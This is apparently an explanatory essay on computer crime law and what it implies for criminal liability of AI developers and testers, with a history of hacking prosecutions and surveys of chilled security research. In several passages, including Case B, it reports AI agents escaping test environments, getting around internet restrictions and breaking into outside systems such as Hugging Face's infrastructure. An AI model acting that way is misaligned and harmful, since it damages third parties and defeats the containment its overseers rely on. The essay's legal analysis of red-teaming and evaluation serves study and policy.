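# What computer crime law teaches about criminal duties for AI developers and the people who test their systems

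## The legal and testing terms the question turns on

Computer crime law punishes people who break into, damage or misuse computers. Most of it dates from the 1980s or later. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Because a researcher looking for security flaws may type the same commands as a thief, these laws exposed researchers to prosecution too. Governments have spent many years trying to remove that risk.

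AI developers may soon be in a similar position. In 2026, while a developer was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), the agents broke into outside systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Most people who look for dangers in an AI system work for its developer or with the developer's permission, and they keep detailed records. Depending largely on how legislators draft the offence, a criminal duty could make developers more careful, give them a reason to test less and write less down, or both.

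### What the prosecution has to prove

To prove a criminal offence, the prosecution must prove every one of its elements. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute published in 1962, divides these elements into conduct, attendant circumstances and results. Each normally comes with a fault element, or mens rea, which is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that makes the person blameworthy.

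Suppose a legislature made it a crime to run an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computer. Running the agent is the conduct, the other person's ownership of the computer is a circumstance, and the break-in is the result. A developer knows it is running an agent but may not know that a break-in will follow, so the level of fault required for each element matters. Under § 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a level of fault that the statute states once applies to every element, unless the statute plainly has another purpose. If the statute states none, the prosecution must show at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants negligence to be enough must say so.

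Failing to install safeguards is an omission, and criminal law limits liability for omissions. Under § 2.01, a person who has done nothing is guilty only if the offence expressly covers the omission or some other law imposes a duty to act. A company that launches an agent without containing it has acted, so this rule gives it little protection. The rule matters more for a company that finds a danger and never reports it, because the statute then has to spell out the duty to report.

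### The fault ladder

The six levels of fault below run from the easiest to prove to the hardest. In every example, a developer's agent gets onto the internet during a test and copies patient records from a clinic's server.

| Level | What the prosecution must prove about fault | The clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | The developer is guilty because the records left the clinic, however good its containment was |
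| Ordinary negligence | A lack of reasonable care | An engineer overlooks one faulty network setting that a careful colleague would have caught |
| Criminal negligence | The person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and missing it was a gross deviation from a reasonable person's care | The team gives hacking tasks to a strong model and never checks whether the test machines can reach the internet |
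| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded such a risk, in gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do | The team leader reads an alert that the agent has reached an outside network and lets the test run over the weekend |
| Knowledge | The person was aware of the circumstances and practically certain of the result | The team leaves the clinic's live server on the task list; it wants only a test score, but it is practically certain that the agent will get in |
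| Purpose | The result was the person's conscious object | The team sends the agent to fetch the records |

The Code has tests only for criminal negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. Ordinary negligence is the standard in civil suits for damages. The Code allows strict liability for "violations", its least serious class of offence, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant not to require fault. Some states have enacted much the same limit. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a person can commit a violation without fault, but not a murder, a felony or a misdemeanor.

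Criminal negligence and recklessness share most of their legal test but differ on awareness. A reckless developer saw the risk and went on, while a negligent one should have seen it. Testing is meant to make developers aware of risks, so it affects this distinction more than any other between levels of fault. A company that never tests its agents can truthfully answer a charge of recklessness by saying it did not know of the danger, but a company whose staff wrote the danger down cannot. An offence of criminal negligence would cover the company that never tested, which is an argument for having one. Even so, a prosecutor would probably find it easier to convict the company that tested, because its own files show what risks there were to notice.

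Under § 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. A manager who strongly suspects that the test environment is open to the internet and deliberately avoids asking may therefore "know" that it is.

The word "unjustifiable" also helps testers somewhat. In judging the risk, a court considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person. Measuring what a model can do is a better reason to switch off its safeguards than saving money. But that reason covers only the risk that the measurement requires, so it would hardly excuse failing to check a firewall.

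A company has no mind, so courts have to find the fault in the people who work for it. Under American federal law, since the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central v. United States*, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law used to be much narrower. The offender had to represent the company's "directing mind and will", a test that Parliament relaxed for economic crimes in December 2023, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Corporate criminal liability*. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of his or her authority. The law firm Dechert, in *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), includes computer misuse among these offences, and the clearest example in Chambers'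 *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* is gross negligence manslaughter, a crime of carelessness. Seniority depends on real influence over decisions, whatever the job title, and good compliance procedures are no defence, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A head of evaluations who decides how a laboratory runs its tests could well qualify as a senior manager, but an engineer who misconfigured one of those tests probably would not.

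### Four ways to protect a tester

In the United States, the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Most modern criminal codes also state the prosecution's burden of proof, as the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* notes. A legal protection helps a tester most when the prosecution must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

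Excluding testers' conduct from the offence's definition protects them most fully. If the offence covers only access "other than for good-faith security research", the prosecution has to prove that the access was something else, and a weak case may never reach trial. If the exception sits apart from the definition, courts may treat it as a defence. An exclusion can also block private lawsuits. The CFAA lets victims sue over violations of the same statute, so conduct outside its definitions gives them no claim under it, though they may still have a claim under other law, such as contract or copyright.

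A defence is weaker because it applies to conduct the statute forbids. The tester must present evidence for the defence and, in some cases, prove it. For example, one defence in § 2.04 of the Code protects a person who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, but the defendant must prove that this is more likely than not what happened. By the time a tester can raise a defence in court, they have already been charged and paid for a lawyer. Whether a defence also works against a civil plaintiff depends on the statute, and a defence "to prosecution" would not.

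A charging policy tells prosecutors when to bring a case. The main example is the US Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual that deals with the CFAA. Under this policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research, which means testing solely to find or fix flaws, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the main aim of improving security. No burden of proof applies because no court hears the argument, but in practice the researcher's lawyer has to persuade the prosecutor. The department can change the policy, and its closing paragraph gives defendants no enforceable rights. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or affect civil claims. For this reason, according to Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research*, researchers cannot take it as a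 concrete assurance.

The last term is "safe harbor", a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its systems. HackerOne, which runs programmes through which researchers report flaws to other companies, has written standard versions for its customers. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the customer declares good-faith research authorized and promises not to pursue the researcher. HackerOne (2026) announced a version for AI research in January. It adds limited exemptions from the customer's terms of service and support for the researcher if a third party brings a claim, but covers only AI systems that the customer owns or controls. A safe harbor binds only the company that gives it, not prosecutors or other possible plaintiffs, and a researcher who relies on it has to show that the testing stayed within its terms.

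In one respect, though, the promise can protect researchers more than a charging policy does. Authorization usually comes from the system's owner, so a researcher who keeps within the promise has arguably not committed the hacking offence at all. That advantage disappears if the offence doesn't depend on authorization, and an offence of careless AI development might not.

### Testing as work

Red-teaming began as a military exercise in which "red" stood for the Soviet Union, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). In AI, it means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a working definition of structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration, but notes a lack of consensus on the term's scope. If a statute exempted "red-teaming" without defining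 it, courts would have to decide what the term covers.

Much of this work happens with the developer's permission. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how one large company arranges it. Internal teams usually set the first priorities, and outside experts in fields such as medicine or law then widen the search. The company chooses which version of the model they get. Early in development, this can be a version without any safety mitigations, because the company wants to learn how dangerous the model is without them. Red-teamers typically record their prompts, the model's answers, the kind of problem, and a risk rating with reasons. A dated note that rates a danger as high would be as useful to a prosecutor as to the engineer who has to fix the problem. Some testers work for outsourcing firms under contract to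 test other companies' systems, as did some of the interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025).

Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluating an agent requires tasks with solutions, a model, the tools and prompts around the model, and software that hosts the test, tracks the steps and grades the outcome. A full log contains the agent's instructions, its actions, the responses from its environment and often its written reasoning, which may show signs of intent before the agent acts. Because a run can last thousands of steps, a developer may hold a complete record of a danger that no employee has read, and holding that record does not by itself make the developer aware of its contents.

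There are few outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private ones, along with government bodies in the United States and Britain, and describes evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. They have mostly tested models through a software interface. In March 2026 METR tried a closer arrangement, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such visits continuous, under agreements that set the evaluators' access and commit the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The paper also warns that sharing incident reports and board minutes may expose them to compelled disclosure, which may make companies reluctant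 to share them.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center has organised such disclosures since 1988, and its *CERT Guide to CVD* distinguishes several roles, including the finder of the flaw, the reporter who notifies the vendor, the vendor, the deployer who has to install the fix, and a coordinator. The finder may have searched for the flaw without anyone's permission. The report is in effect a signed account of what the finder did, and once it arrives, the vendor can no longer say it was unaware of the flaw.

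### Three cases

In Case A, an outside researcher tests a deployed AI model without permission and finds that it leaks other users' data. The argument would be about authorization, because the researcher was free to use the service but not to see other users' data. Under the Department of Justice's policy, prosecutors may charge someone who is authorized to use only his own account on a web service and accesses another person's, but they should decline to charge good-faith research. Much would depend on how many records the researcher opened and what happened to them afterwards. It is also uncertain whether prompting a model to reveal data counts as entering an account.

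Case B is a company team that runs a capable agent, with lowered safeguards, in a test environment that turns out not to be sealed. Something very close happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI described the testing as routine and said it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. It also called the models' actions unintended. On that account, OpenAI had neither purpose nor knowledge, so the dispute would be over criminal negligence and recklessness. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their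 test environments. If someone read and understood a sign but set it aside, that points to recklessness rather than the negligence of everyone missing it, and only the company's internal records could show which happened.

Case C is a company that releases a model after its own testers reported a serious danger. Their report is strong evidence that the company was aware of the danger, so the company would have to argue that the remaining risk was small or worth taking. It might also argue that the report never reached a senior manager, which could decide the case because an English court would look for the fault in someone at that level. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing evaluators' findings. That makes it more likely that somebody acts on the findings, but that employee's knowledge could also be used to convict the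 company.

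## How hacking laws came to cover security research, 1984–2012

### A film, a hospital and a rushed bill

By many accounts, the history of the CFAA begins with *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager mistakes the computer that controls America's nuclear weapons for a video game. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), President Reagan reportedly watched it at Camp David and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the plot was possible. Also in 1983, a group of adolescents known as the 414 Gang broke into a computer at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They reached the radiation records of 6,000 past and present patients and could have altered the doses.

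No money was at stake at the hospital, and existing law dealt mainly with theft and fraud. The Justice Department told the Senate in 1983 that its lawyers were trying to fit "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft".

Congress passed its first computer crime statute in October 1984. It covered only classified information, financial and credit records, and government computers, but one clause was broader than the Senate wanted. The clause made it a crime to disclose information from a government computer without authorization and, as worded, applied even to documents any citizen could demand under the Freedom of Information Act. The Senate voted unanimously to narrow it on the next-to-last day of the session, but the House never took up the amendment, and the original wording became law in hundreds of pages of crime legislation attached to a spending bill. Senators Mathias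 and Leahy describe this history in their additional views to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986). The bill it accompanied repaired the clause and gave the CFAA much of its present shape.

That report is surprisingly cautious. The committee rejected calls for "as sweeping a Federal statute as possible" and chose to cover only federal and bank computers and crimes that crossed state lines. It changed the fault element for several offences from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to spare people who "stumble into" someone else's files. It also set a $1,000 minimum loss for the new felony of damaging data, and protected government employees who look at the wrong file, technicians making authorized repairs, and leasing firms that cut off customers who don't pay.

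People who test other people's systems got no such protection. The statute's only express exemption, then and now, is for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The committee also expected anyone who got into a system by mistake to "withdraw immediately", and thought prosecution was warranted if the person deliberately stayed. A researcher who gets into an unsecured system by accident and then looks around to see how serious the problem is is deliberately staying.

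### Morris and the intent to cause damage

A difficult case soon arose under the new damage clause. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) to show how poor network security was. He meant it to use little computing time and to skip machines that already had a copy. But he worried that programmers would block it by having their machines falsely report a copy, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven, which turned out to be far too often. After he released the worm on 2 November, machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. The estimated cost of dealing with it ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

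Prosecutors charged Morris with intentionally accessing federal interest computers without authorization and thereby causing a loss of $1,000 or more. He argued that they also had to prove he intended the loss. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), partly because Congress had put a mental-state requirement before both the access and the damage in the 1984 law but only before the access in its 1986 amendment. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

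Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorization, since he had accounts on several networked computers. The court answered that he had used a mail program and a user-lookup program in ways unrelated to their intended function, and that the worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account. Most security flaws are also found by using a program in a way it was not intended to be used.

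The worm was hardly security research. Morris ran it on thousands of strangers' live machines, designed it to be hard to kill, and released it from MIT to hide where it came from. But the ruling on intent also applies to a careful tester who means only to look and breaks something by accident. Defendants have rarely contested fault elsewhere in these laws. Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, found that they had challenged it only under clauses that also required damage, and cites a 1996 case in which the Ninth Circuit rejected the same argument Morris had made.

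### How the CFAA grew

Congress then dropped most of the caution it had shown in 1986. In 1994 it gave victims a right to sue. In 1996 it replaced "federal interest computer" with "protected computer", which included any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. It also made obtaining any information from a protected computer an offence if the conduct involved an interstate or foreign communication. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) describes the purpose as "closing gaps in the law". In 2001 Congress extended the definition to computers abroad, and in 2008 it removed the requirement of an interstate or foreign communication.

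The table lists the offences as they stood after 2008, using the text in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The maximum terms are for a first conviction and exclude the longer terms for causing serious injury or death.

| Clause | Fault required | Harm required | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) National security information | Knowing access, reason to believe the information could hurt the country, and wilful disclosure or retention | None | 10 years |
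| (a)(2) Obtaining information | Intentional access | None | 1 year, or 5 with an aggravating factor |
| (a)(3) Trespass on a non-public government computer | Intentional access | None, but on a shared computer the access must affect the government's use | 1 year |
| (a)(4) Fraud | Knowledge and intent to defraud | The offender obtains something of value | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) Sending harmful code | Intent to damage | Damage | 1 year, or 10 for listed harms |
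| (a)(5)(B) Reckless damage | Intentional access, recklessness about damage | Damage | 1 year, or 5 for listed harms |
| (a)(5)(C) Other damage | Intentional access only | Damage and loss | 1 year |
| (a)(6) Trafficking in passwords | Knowledge and intent to defraud | None | 1 year |
| (a)(7) Extortion | Intent to extort | None | 5 years |

Nearly all of these offences depend on a lack of authorization, which the statute never defines. It does define "exceeds authorized access", but essentially as using authorized access to obtain information that one is "not entitled" to. The statute does not settle whether an owner can withhold permission through a password, a warning letter or a line in a website's terms. Until the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* (2021), federal courts disagreed about how much an owner could forbid by contract.

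Clause (a)(2) matters most to researchers because it requires no harm. The committee explained in 1986, and repeated in 1996, that "obtaining" information includes merely reading it. In 1986 the clause protected the privacy of bank and credit records. Since the 1996 amendment it has applied to any protected computer, which courts have read to include every computer connected to the internet. A researcher who opens one stranger's record to confirm a flaw has therefore obtained information. If the access was intentional and unauthorized, the researcher has committed the offence, even if they then report the flaw.

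Money thresholds do little to keep small cases out. Since 2008, prosecutors have needed to show $5,000 of loss only when they charge a damage offence as a felony, and they can instead show certain other harms, such as damage to ten or more computers in a year. Loss includes the cost of responding to the incident and assessing the damage, so a company that hires consultants to investigate a researcher's report can pass $5,000 without repairing anything.

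Meeting the same $5,000 threshold also allows a private lawsuit. Because the right to sue is tied to the criminal offences, each expansion of those offences also expanded civil liability. The company deciding whether to sue a researcher may be the one whose flaw the researcher exposed. In 2001 Congress barred suits under the CFAA for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. This protected a company from CFAA suits over a flaw it had carelessly left in its product, even though the researcher who found the flaw could still face one.

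Penalties can also escalate quickly. Obtaining information is normally a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the offender acts for financial gain, if the information is worth more than $5,000, or if the act furthers another crime or tort under federal or state law. All fifty states have their own computer misuse laws, so prosecutors can often find another crime to cite. They can also charge the same download under several clauses. Some of this overlap was deliberate. In its 1996 report, the committee welcomed overlap between two parts of (a)(2) because it avoided arguments over which one applied.

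### Britain's access offence and the Cuthbert case

Britain made hacking a crime after a prosecution failed. Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold had got into Prestel, British Telecom's early online service, and prosecutors charged them with forgery for lack of a more suitable offence. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1987, the House of Lords agreed in 1988, and Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* two years later. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function, with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not cause damage or succeed in getting in. The knowledge requirement protects people who honestly think they have permission, but a good purpose is no defence for someone who knows they lack it.

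On New Year's Eve 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a security tester working for the bank ABN Amro, gave his details to a charity website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. British Telecom ran the donation system. Cuthbert said he then tested the site's security, which his lawyer described as "nudging the door". On 6 October 2005, a London magistrates' court convicted him under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and fined him £400, with £600 in costs.

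The judge convicted Cuthbert "with some considerable regret", according to *Tsunami hacker convicted* (Oates, 2005). He said unauthorised access was an offence "however praiseworthy the motives" (iTnews, *The Cuthbert conviction*). The Register's *Security pros savage Tsunami hacker verdict* (2005) suggested that Cuthbert might never work in the industry again and that the case could lose the police the goodwill of the experts they relied on. The case is the period's clearest example of a small, apparently harmless test that led to a conviction which stood.

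### Copy protection and hacking tools

Laws on copyright and on tools also applied to researchers who never accessed anyone else's computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had films, music and software piracy in mind, but the software in a car, a phone or a medical device is also a copyrighted work. Researchers often have to bypass a lock to examine that software, even on a device they have bought. The section also bans making or distributing tools designed mainly for bypassing such locks. Rights holders can sue, and a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

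Unlike the CFAA, the DMCA had an exemption for security testing from the start, but it was narrow. The tester needed authorization from the computer's owner or operator, and the testing could not break any other law, including the CFAA. In deciding whether the exemption applied, a court had to consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the system's developer. A separate exemption for encryption research required a good-faith effort to get permission first. Congress also let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years from the ban on bypassing a lock, but not from the ban on tools for doing so.

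European governments wrote their own offences covering hacking tools after the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) called for them. Article 6 of the convention exempted people who make or hold tools for authorised testing. Germany's § 202c, in force from August 2007, set a penalty of up to one year in prison for preparing a data-spying or interception offence by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose was to commit one. Security professionals objected that a password cracker is the same program whether a thief or an administrator runs it.

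In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from a security entrepreneur, a university teacher and a computer user, but its reasoning helped them. It held that the offence did not threaten them, because a program falls under § 202c only if someone developed or modified it to commit such crimes, not merely because it is suitable for them. The court also reasoned that a person who obtains real malware for testing does not intend to prepare an offence.

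Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force in England from October 2008, criminalises making or supplying an article with the intention that it be used for a computer misuse offence. It also criminalises supplying one "believing that it is likely to be used" for that purpose. The German court's test concerns why someone wrote the program, while the belief offence concerns what the supplier expects other people to do with it. A researcher who publishes a working demonstration of a flaw usually expects some criminals to download it. On the wording alone, whether that researcher is guilty depends on the meaning of "likely", which Parliament did not define.

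### When telling people about a flaw became the offence

In two American cases, the alleged wrong was the disclosure itself. While working for Tornado Development, a Los Angeles company that offered email through a website, Bret McDanel found that users' login details appeared in the web address, so the next site a user visited could record them. Tornado did not fix the flaw. In 2000, some months after leaving the company, McDanel emailed about 5,600 of its customers and directed them to a page that explained the flaw. Tornado shut down its system, tried to delete the messages from its customers' accounts, and eventually fixed the flaw.

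Prosecutors charged McDanel under (a)(5)(A), the clause normally used against viruses. The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. According to Sprigman's *The Federal Government's Strange Cyber-Defamation Case Against Bret McDanel* (2003), the government claimed that McDanel's emails to customers had overloaded Tornado's servers and that telling the public about the flaw was itself damage. McDanel had told the company about the flaw before he told its customers, and Sprigman notes that prosecutors accepted that the flaw was real. A judge sitting without a jury convicted McDanel in 2002, and he spent 16 months in custody. On appeal, his lawyers argued that reporting a flaw does not impair a system's integrity. In October 2003 the government agreed and asked the appeals court to overturn the conviction. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits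 Convicted Man Is No Hacker* (2003) reported that a spokesman for the prosecutors could recall no other such reversal in seven years.

Five years later a public transport agency made a similar argument in a civil suit. Three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, had found ways to ride the Boston subway without paying and planned to present them at the DEF CON hacker conference. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued them and MIT under the CFAA. On Saturday 9 August 2008 a duty judge issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the talk. According to the Digital Media Law Project, he accepted at the hearing that a conference presentation could be the "transmission" of a program and that lost fares could be "damage". The MBTA argued in its brief that "transmission" included "verbal transmissions". In *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority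 v. Anderson et al*, the students answered that the CFAA did not regulate pure speech.

On 19 August another judge dissolved the order and refused a further five-month ban, as eWeek's *MBTA Loses Gag Order Battle Against MIT Security Researchers* reported, but the conference was already over. The order had also failed to keep the attack secret, because the MBTA had put enough detail to repeat it into its own public court filing, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. No prosecutor was involved at any stage. A plausible reading of a vague statute had been enough for the MBTA to get the order from a judge working at the weekend.

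### Drew, Auernheimer and Swartz

Three more prosecutions had less to do with security research, but they tested the meaning of statutory language that researchers depended on. In 2006 Lori Drew, a Missouri mother, helped create a false MySpace profile of a teenage boy. The profile was used to befriend and then torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, could not charge Drew with the death. In May 2008 they charged her with conspiracy and with obtaining information through unauthorized access, arguing that breaking MySpace's terms of service made the access unauthorized. That November a jury convicted her only of misdemeanours. The trial judge set those convictions aside in August 2009, holding that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague if a breach of terms were enough. Many websites' terms forbid security testing,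 so on the prosecution's theory, researchers who broke those terms could have been prosecuted.

Andrew Auernheimer's case is less clear-cut. In June 2010 his associate Daniel Spitler noticed that an AT&T web server would return an iPad owner's email address, without requiring a password, to anyone who sent it the number of the device's SIM card. Spitler wrote a script that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. Exposing the leak served the public, but a few dozen addresses would have proved it, and the group's chat logs included talk of phishing and of betting against AT&T's shares. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer in November 2012 of identity fraud and of conspiracy to access computers without authorization. Prosecutors made the conspiracy a felony by tying it to a violation of New Jersey's own computer crime law,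 so the same unauthorized access counted under both the federal and state statutes. He received a 41-month sentence in March 2013. In April 2014 the Third Circuit vacated the conviction because New Jersey was the wrong place for the trial, and did not decide whether the access had been unauthorized.

Aaron Swartz, a programmer and campaigner for open access to research, used MIT's network in late 2010 and early 2011 to download several million articles from JSTOR, a library of academic journals. He was not looking for security flaws. When JSTOR and MIT blocked him, he changed his computer's identifying details, and he later connected a laptop directly to the network in a wiring closet. A federal grand jury indicted him in July 2011 on four counts. A new indictment in September 2012 raised that to thirteen: two of wire fraud, five of computer fraud, five of obtaining information and one of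 reckless damage. Much of the increase came from prosecutors dividing the downloading by date and charging it under more than one clause. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The theoretical maximum sentence was decades, while his lawyers described plea offers of a few months, and a gap that large gives even an innocent defendant a strong reason to plead guilty.

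### The case for broad drafting

Legislators had good reasons to write these laws broadly. Technology changes faster than statutes do, and Congress left a gap by mistake in 1994. While trying to widen the damage offence, it removed protection from government and bank computers that weren't used in interstate communications, and had to restore it in 1996. In Britain, a few weeks after Cuthbert's conviction, a district judge found that a teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer had no case to answer, because an email server is there to receive email. SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions* called the conviction and this ruling "counter-intuitive". The High Court reversed the ruling in 2006, and Parliament rewrote section 3 of the Act to cover such attacks.

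Intent is also hard to prove. Morris had built limits on copying into his program and could say, truthfully as far as anyone knows, that he never wanted any machine to crash. If prosecutors had needed to prove that he did, he would probably have gone free. The 1996 report argued that a law punishing only deliberate or reckless damage would "openly invite hackers to break into computer systems". Motive is even harder to prove. If a wish to improve security were a complete answer to the charge, every intruder would claim one, so the judge in Cuthbert's case had some reason not to weigh it.

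These arguments justify laws that cover new kinds of computer and new methods of attack, but they do little to justify leaving authorization undefined or stretching "damage" to include bad publicity. Prosecutors didn't need the theories they used against McDanel and Drew to prosecute people like Morris or the 414 Gang, and neither theory lasted. Intent was also not hard to prove against the people closest to genuine research. McDanel and the MIT students had announced what they were doing, and the judge convicted Cuthbert while accepting that his motives might be good.

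Broad laws also depend on prosecutors' restraint. In 1986, Mathias and Leahy counted on "the discretion not to prosecute" to deal with harmless cases that the new wording still covered. Prosecutors in McDanel's case exercised that discretion only after he had served his time, and a private plaintiff like the MBTA has no duty to exercise it.

The 1996 argument for punishing accidental damage depends on the intruder having meant to break in. In the committee's words, "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". A developer whose agent escapes from a test has usually not meant to enter anyone's computer, so a legislature that wants to punish the carelessness has to base the crime on how the developer ran the test.

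## How much research the laws deterred

The convictions of Cuthbert and McDanel show what could happen to someone who tested a system or reported a flaw, but not how many other people heard about such cases and decided not to test a product. That chilling effect is hard to measure because tests that were never run leave no record. Most of the evidence comes from asking researchers what they feared and what work they gave up.

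### Two American surveys

In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought companies, researchers and civil liberties groups together to discuss how people report security flaws. One of their working groups surveyed 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States, for NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016). Respondents could choose several reasons for hesitating before reporting a flaw, and 60% chose concern about threats of legal action.

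Most of them reported flaws anyway. In the same survey, 92% said they usually told the vendor or a coordinator, and 4% said they usually told nobody. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might change what researchers did in particular cases. The question asked about usual behaviour, so someone who reported nine flaws and hid the tenth would count as reporting them. The group also recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and it expected to reach mainly people who had dealt with disclosure before. It did not ask whether fear had stopped anyone from looking for flaws.

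Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, asked researchers whether legal concerns had deterred them. They invited 1,369 people who had posted on security mailing lists, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed the survey. To avoid leading them, the team listed legal concerns among five possible reasons for not studying a product, which also included a lack of computing power. About 38% agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them leave a target alone. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree about legal concerns as about the other reasons, but they were also slightly more likely to strongly disagree. Legal risk seems to deter some researchers strongly and others hardly at all.

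A second set of questions produced a lower figure. About half of the respondents had feared legal action, and just over half of those, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, had dropped or changed a project because of it. Some answers were inconsistent. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also said legal concerns had kept them away from a target.

The low response rate matters more. Researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and if nobody who ignored the invitation had ever dropped a target, the true share would be only 3%. That assumption is extreme. The survey is also biased in the other direction, because it sampled people active on mailing lists and so missed anyone whom legal trouble had already driven out of the field.

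### The British campaign's figures

In Britain most of the numbers come from the CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of security companies that wants Parliament to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. *Time for reform* (2020), by the campaign and the technology trade body techUK, reports a survey of 46 people, recruited mainly through the two groups' newsletters, mailing lists and social media. Of these, 80% had worried about breaking the law. Among the individual researchers, 58% said the Act had been a barrier to their own or their colleagues' work, and 23% believed it had stopped them from preventing harm to businesses or the public.

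The more useful questions were about which everyday techniques break the law. When asked about port scanning (checking which services a machine offers to the network), 38% said it was a breach, 44% said it was not, and the rest were unsure. Opinion was also divided, 28% to 38%, on testing a product whose maker has no disclosure policy. These answers don't depend on anyone's memory of what they gave up. If professionals disagree this much about what is a crime, some are probably avoiding lawful work and others taking risks they don't know about.

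The CyberUp Campaign's next survey, reported in *Bringing the UK's cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023), had 79 respondents, but far fewer answered each question. Only 25 people answered whether the Act was a barrier, and 60% of them said it was. Respondents also said that fear of breaching the Act had led them to drop or never start about a third of their investigations into attackers and over a third of their vulnerability research. This is the only survey here that estimates the share of work lost, but the campaign did not say how many people provided those figures. It then claimed that a better law would have made the benefits of British vulnerability research at least three times as large. If a third of the work is lost, however, restoring it would make the total only 1.5 times as large.

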